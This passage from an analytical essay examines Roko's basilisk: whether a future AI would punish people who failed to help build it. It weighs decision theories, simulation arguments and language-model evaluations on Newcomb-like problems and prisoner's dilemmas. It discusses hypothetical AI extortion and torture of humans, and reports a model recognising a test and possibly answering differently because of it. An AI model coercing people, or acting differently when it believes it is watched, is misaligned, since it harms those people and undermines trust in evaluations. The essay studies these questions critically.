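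In one case, a CDT agent might have reason to punish someone for a choice made before the agent existed. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that CDT then recommends taking one box. The usual reason is that the chooser might be the simulation, in which case her choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Similarly, an AI might suspect that it is a simulation the woman is running in 2026 to help her decide. If it is, punishing her would cause her to help the real AI, which is worth 5 in the three-outcome game. If it isn't, punishing her loses 1. An AI that cared about what happened outside the simulation would therefore punish her if it thought the chance that it was simulated was above 1/6.

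But no human can simulate a superintelligence in her head. An AI that can instantly multiply two 1,000-digit numbers can be fairly sure that it doesn't exist only in someone's imagination.

### Where a different rule could come from

A CDT agent that judges every change to itself by the effects will therefore never adopt the rule that Roko's argument needs. Soares and Fallenstein took this as a reason for designers to work on decision theory themselves instead of leaving the AI to correct its own mistakes. To have that rule, an AI would have to start with it or change its view of what makes a decision good.

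Builders might have practical reasons to give the AI such a rule. Someone writing a program that will play against its own copy determines both players' moves, so she does better by writing one that cooperates. If she expects her AI to deal often with copies of itself, she may want it to reason this way in general. But it is hard to say what would follow if an algorithm gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. Soares and Fallenstein left this problem open, and Schwarz later raised it against functional decision theory.

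An AI could also be persuaded to change its decision theory. A philosopher who has always favoured taking both boxes may read a paper and decide that she was wrong. She has changed her view of how to judge choices, rather than picking a new theory for its effects. Soares and Fallenstein's agent can't do this, since it evaluates every change by CDT. An AI that learned to reason from human writing might be more like the philosopher, and could be persuaded either to adopt CDT or to abandon it.

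Abandoning CDT for evidential decision theory (EDT) would not be enough to give the AI a reason to punish, because it would also have to set aside its knowledge that the person had refused to help. Evidence that AI systems favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem therefore only weakly supports the claim that they would carry out a threat that had already failed.

### What language models say they would do

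In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for testing language models. Some questions test capability by asking what CDT or EDT would recommend in a given case. Another 130 test attitudes by asking what the model itself favours, and each answer counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. Models that did better on the capability questions tended to give attitude answers that agreed with EDT.

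The models in that study are now old, but Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) repeated the test on the company's recent models and found the same correlation. Both understanding and agreement with EDT also increased when the models used more computation to reason.

An informal test from early 2026 suggests that "agreement with EDT" may be the wrong description. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* gave Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion case to models including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. The models took one box and chose to smoke ("thirder" refers to a separate puzzle about probability). Yudkowsky and Soares's ideal agent makes the same two choices, but so would an agent following one of the refined versions of EDT.

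Anthropic found more direct signs of functional decision theory (FDT). It examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend:

| What Mythos 5 concluded | Transcripts | Times it chose FDT's answer |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agrees with EDT, against CDT | 90 | 90 |
| FDT agrees with CDT, against EDT | 12 | 10 |

In one of these problems, a researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal and then asks a trading AI for $100 million. Mythos 5 chose not to pay, as FDT recommends. But it also recognised the problem, named the paper it came from and noted which answer was expected. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice.

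Mythos 5 did not think in any of the 102 transcripts that FDT recommended an action that both CDT and EDT reject. Punishing someone after seeing her refuse would be such an action, so these results don't show what the model would do in the AI's position. Few of the dataset's questions could show this. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a 2026 review of an earlier Claude model's system card, one of the dataset's creators named only a few kinds of case, such as Parfit's hitchhiker, where it matters whether an agent sets aside what it has seen.

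The same discussion gives reasons to interpret the scores cautiously. Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT on 17 questions, excluding those that also measure other things. By one commenter's count, EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of the 17, so a hidden preference for FDT cannot explain those disagreements. One excluded question asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 said no every time, which counts as a CDT answer but might only mean it thought the warning unnecessary.

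### What they do in games, and after training

A model's choices in a game are somewhat better evidence of how it behaves than its opinions about decision theory. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the instructions did not mention how similar the players were, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level.

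Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, often because it treated the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose roughly at random throughout.

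The models that cooperated mostly did so for their own benefit. They seldom mentioned the other player's welfare, and when the other player was very similar to them, their reasoning often resembled Hofstadter's superrationality. A selfish AI that reasons this way about a copy of itself might do the same about someone who predicted it.

But Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. An AI with this tendency might wrongly believe that people's guesses in 2026 depended on its own policy. It would then overestimate the difference between *hP* (the chance that a person helps a punishing AI) and *hN* (the chance that a person helps a harmless one), and might punish people for no benefit.

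Training can also change a model's views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The experimenters trained Kimi with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. Kimi played a prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. If both players cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, they got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

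The experimenters sampled 16 attempts at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average about −0.07 and the defectors about 1.07, so training favours defection. This continues until all 16 defect and score 0, although they would have scored 1 each if all had cooperated.

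After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked which decision theory is correct. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. According to the post, the setup was very simple and designed to make the effect easy to observe, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary training would change a model. Anthropic also mentions a more general argument that training may favour CDT, because many reinforcement learning methods select actions that cause high reward.

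Kimi's stated view also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, none of its answers called cooperating with a copy irrational. After training, 18 out of 20 did. But when the experimenters asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same situation, every answer was still no, and the reasoning before it often concluded that cooperation was rational.

The same post reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory 100 times out of 100. These answers show that the models have learned the theory and tend to endorse it when asked, but not that either would accept a real loss because of it or still endorse it after more training. One model's answers also don't establish how its whole family behaves, since GPT-5.4 mini would not cooperate even with a player described as completely similar to itself.

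Even an AI that sincerely followed FDT would punish people only if it concluded that its policy had affected what they did. These results make it more plausible that an advanced AI might reject CDT, which is one of Roko's premises, but they do not show that the AI would see any benefit in punishing people.

### Benevolent, indifferent and vengeful AIs

The AI's goals determine how much it values help and what it loses by punishing people. They also affect whether people believe the threat, which is a problem for the benevolent AI that Roko had in mind. Someone who knows only that an AI is benevolent has some reason to expect it not to torture her. To expect torture, she must also believe that the AI would accept it as a means to a good enough end and would see a benefit in it after she had refused to help. Learning more about the AI might reassure her.

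An AI that is indifferent to people, such as one whose only goal is to calculate digits, would lose nothing but resources by punishing them. A small amount of extra help could therefore be enough reason for it to punish many people. But few people would knowingly help to build it. If engineers created it by accident while trying to build a benevolent AI, they meant to help a different AI and would have done the same work whatever the indifferent AI's policy on punishment was.

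A person who did foresee the indifferent AI might also foresee that it would kill everyone. In the three-outcome game, complying is worth −2 to the target and being punished is worth −10. If complying meant helping to destroy humanity and she valued that at −50, she would refuse even if punishment were certain. To change her choice, the AI would have to threaten her with something worse than −50, and she would still have reason to try to stop anyone from building it.

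A vengeful AI is different because it values punishment as an end in itself. Suppose punishing a refuser is worth 1 to it instead of −1. Once she has refused, it gets 1 by punishing her and 0 by not punishing her, so it punishes her even under CDT. It doesn't matter whether she predicted this or had ever heard of the AI. The same is true of an AI that believes people who refused to help deserve to suffer.

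Such an AI is possible, which is a good reason to worry about what values an AI acquires. But it falls outside Roko's argument because it would need no incentive to punish. If it simply enjoyed making people suffer, it would also have no reason to spare those who had helped.

### Building a punisher on purpose

Living people could also make the threat and delegate the punishment to an AI, as some of Schelling's threateners delegated theirs. Suppose a group of engineers announces in 2026 that it is building an AI that will torture everyone who knew about the project and refused to fund it. This would be ordinary extortion, and followers of CDT could attempt it as easily as anyone else, because the announcement comes before the targets decide whether to fund the project.

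The threat is credible only if the engineers would build the punishment into the finished AI. Suppose the AI is nearly ready in 2045. By then people have either given money or refused, so punishing the refusers would not bring in any more. The engineers could leave the punishment out. If they kept it, they would have to release a machine that tortures people, perhaps including their own friends, and trust it never to decide that they had done too little themselves.

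Yudkowsky responded to the idea of a friendly AI that tortured people by saying he "would just build a different AI instead", as quoted in RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*. The engineers could do the same, and the people they target know this.

A target might think there is a 10% chance that this group will be the one to build a superintelligence, a 50% chance that it would still include the punishment, and an 80% chance that the AI would then find her and carry it out. Together, these give her a 4% chance of being punished. In the three-outcome game, she should comply only if that chance is above 20%, so she refuses. If the punishment were a hundred times worse, a chance above 0.2% would be enough. But the worse the punishment, the harder it is to believe that the engineers would go through with it.

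The AI's builders could try to commit themselves to the punishment, for example by handing control of the project to fanatics or by building the punishment in early and making it hard to remove. But unlike a future AI, they exist at the same time as the people they threaten, so the police can arrest them and rival projects can recruit their staff.

Fear might hold such a group together for a while. Each engineer might keep working because she expects the others to finish the AI and have it punish her for leaving. But this fear lasts only as long as she expects them to continue, and they can all escape it by agreeing to build a harmless AI.

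Yudkowsky's remark also bears on the AI in Roko's scenario, which is supposed to find its own reason to punish. Before an AI exists, its builders can probably predict its behavior better than anyone else can. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which programmers can tell with 90% accuracy whether their AI will cooperate with them. Suppose an AI's builders can tell equally well whether it would punish people, and they scrap any design they think would. They would complete 10% of the designs that would punish people and 90% of the harmless ones. A policy of punishing would then make the AI more likely to exist only if frightened donors made the project more than nine times as likely to succeed.

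Builders may understand their AI much less well than this. If they were right only 60% of the time, they would complete 40% of the punishing designs and 60% of the harmless ones. Donors would then have to make success more than one and a half times as likely for punishing to improve an AI's chances of being built. If the builders could do no better than chance, they would reject a punishing AI no more often than a harmless one. But then it is hard to see how donors who have never worked on the AI could tell what it would do.
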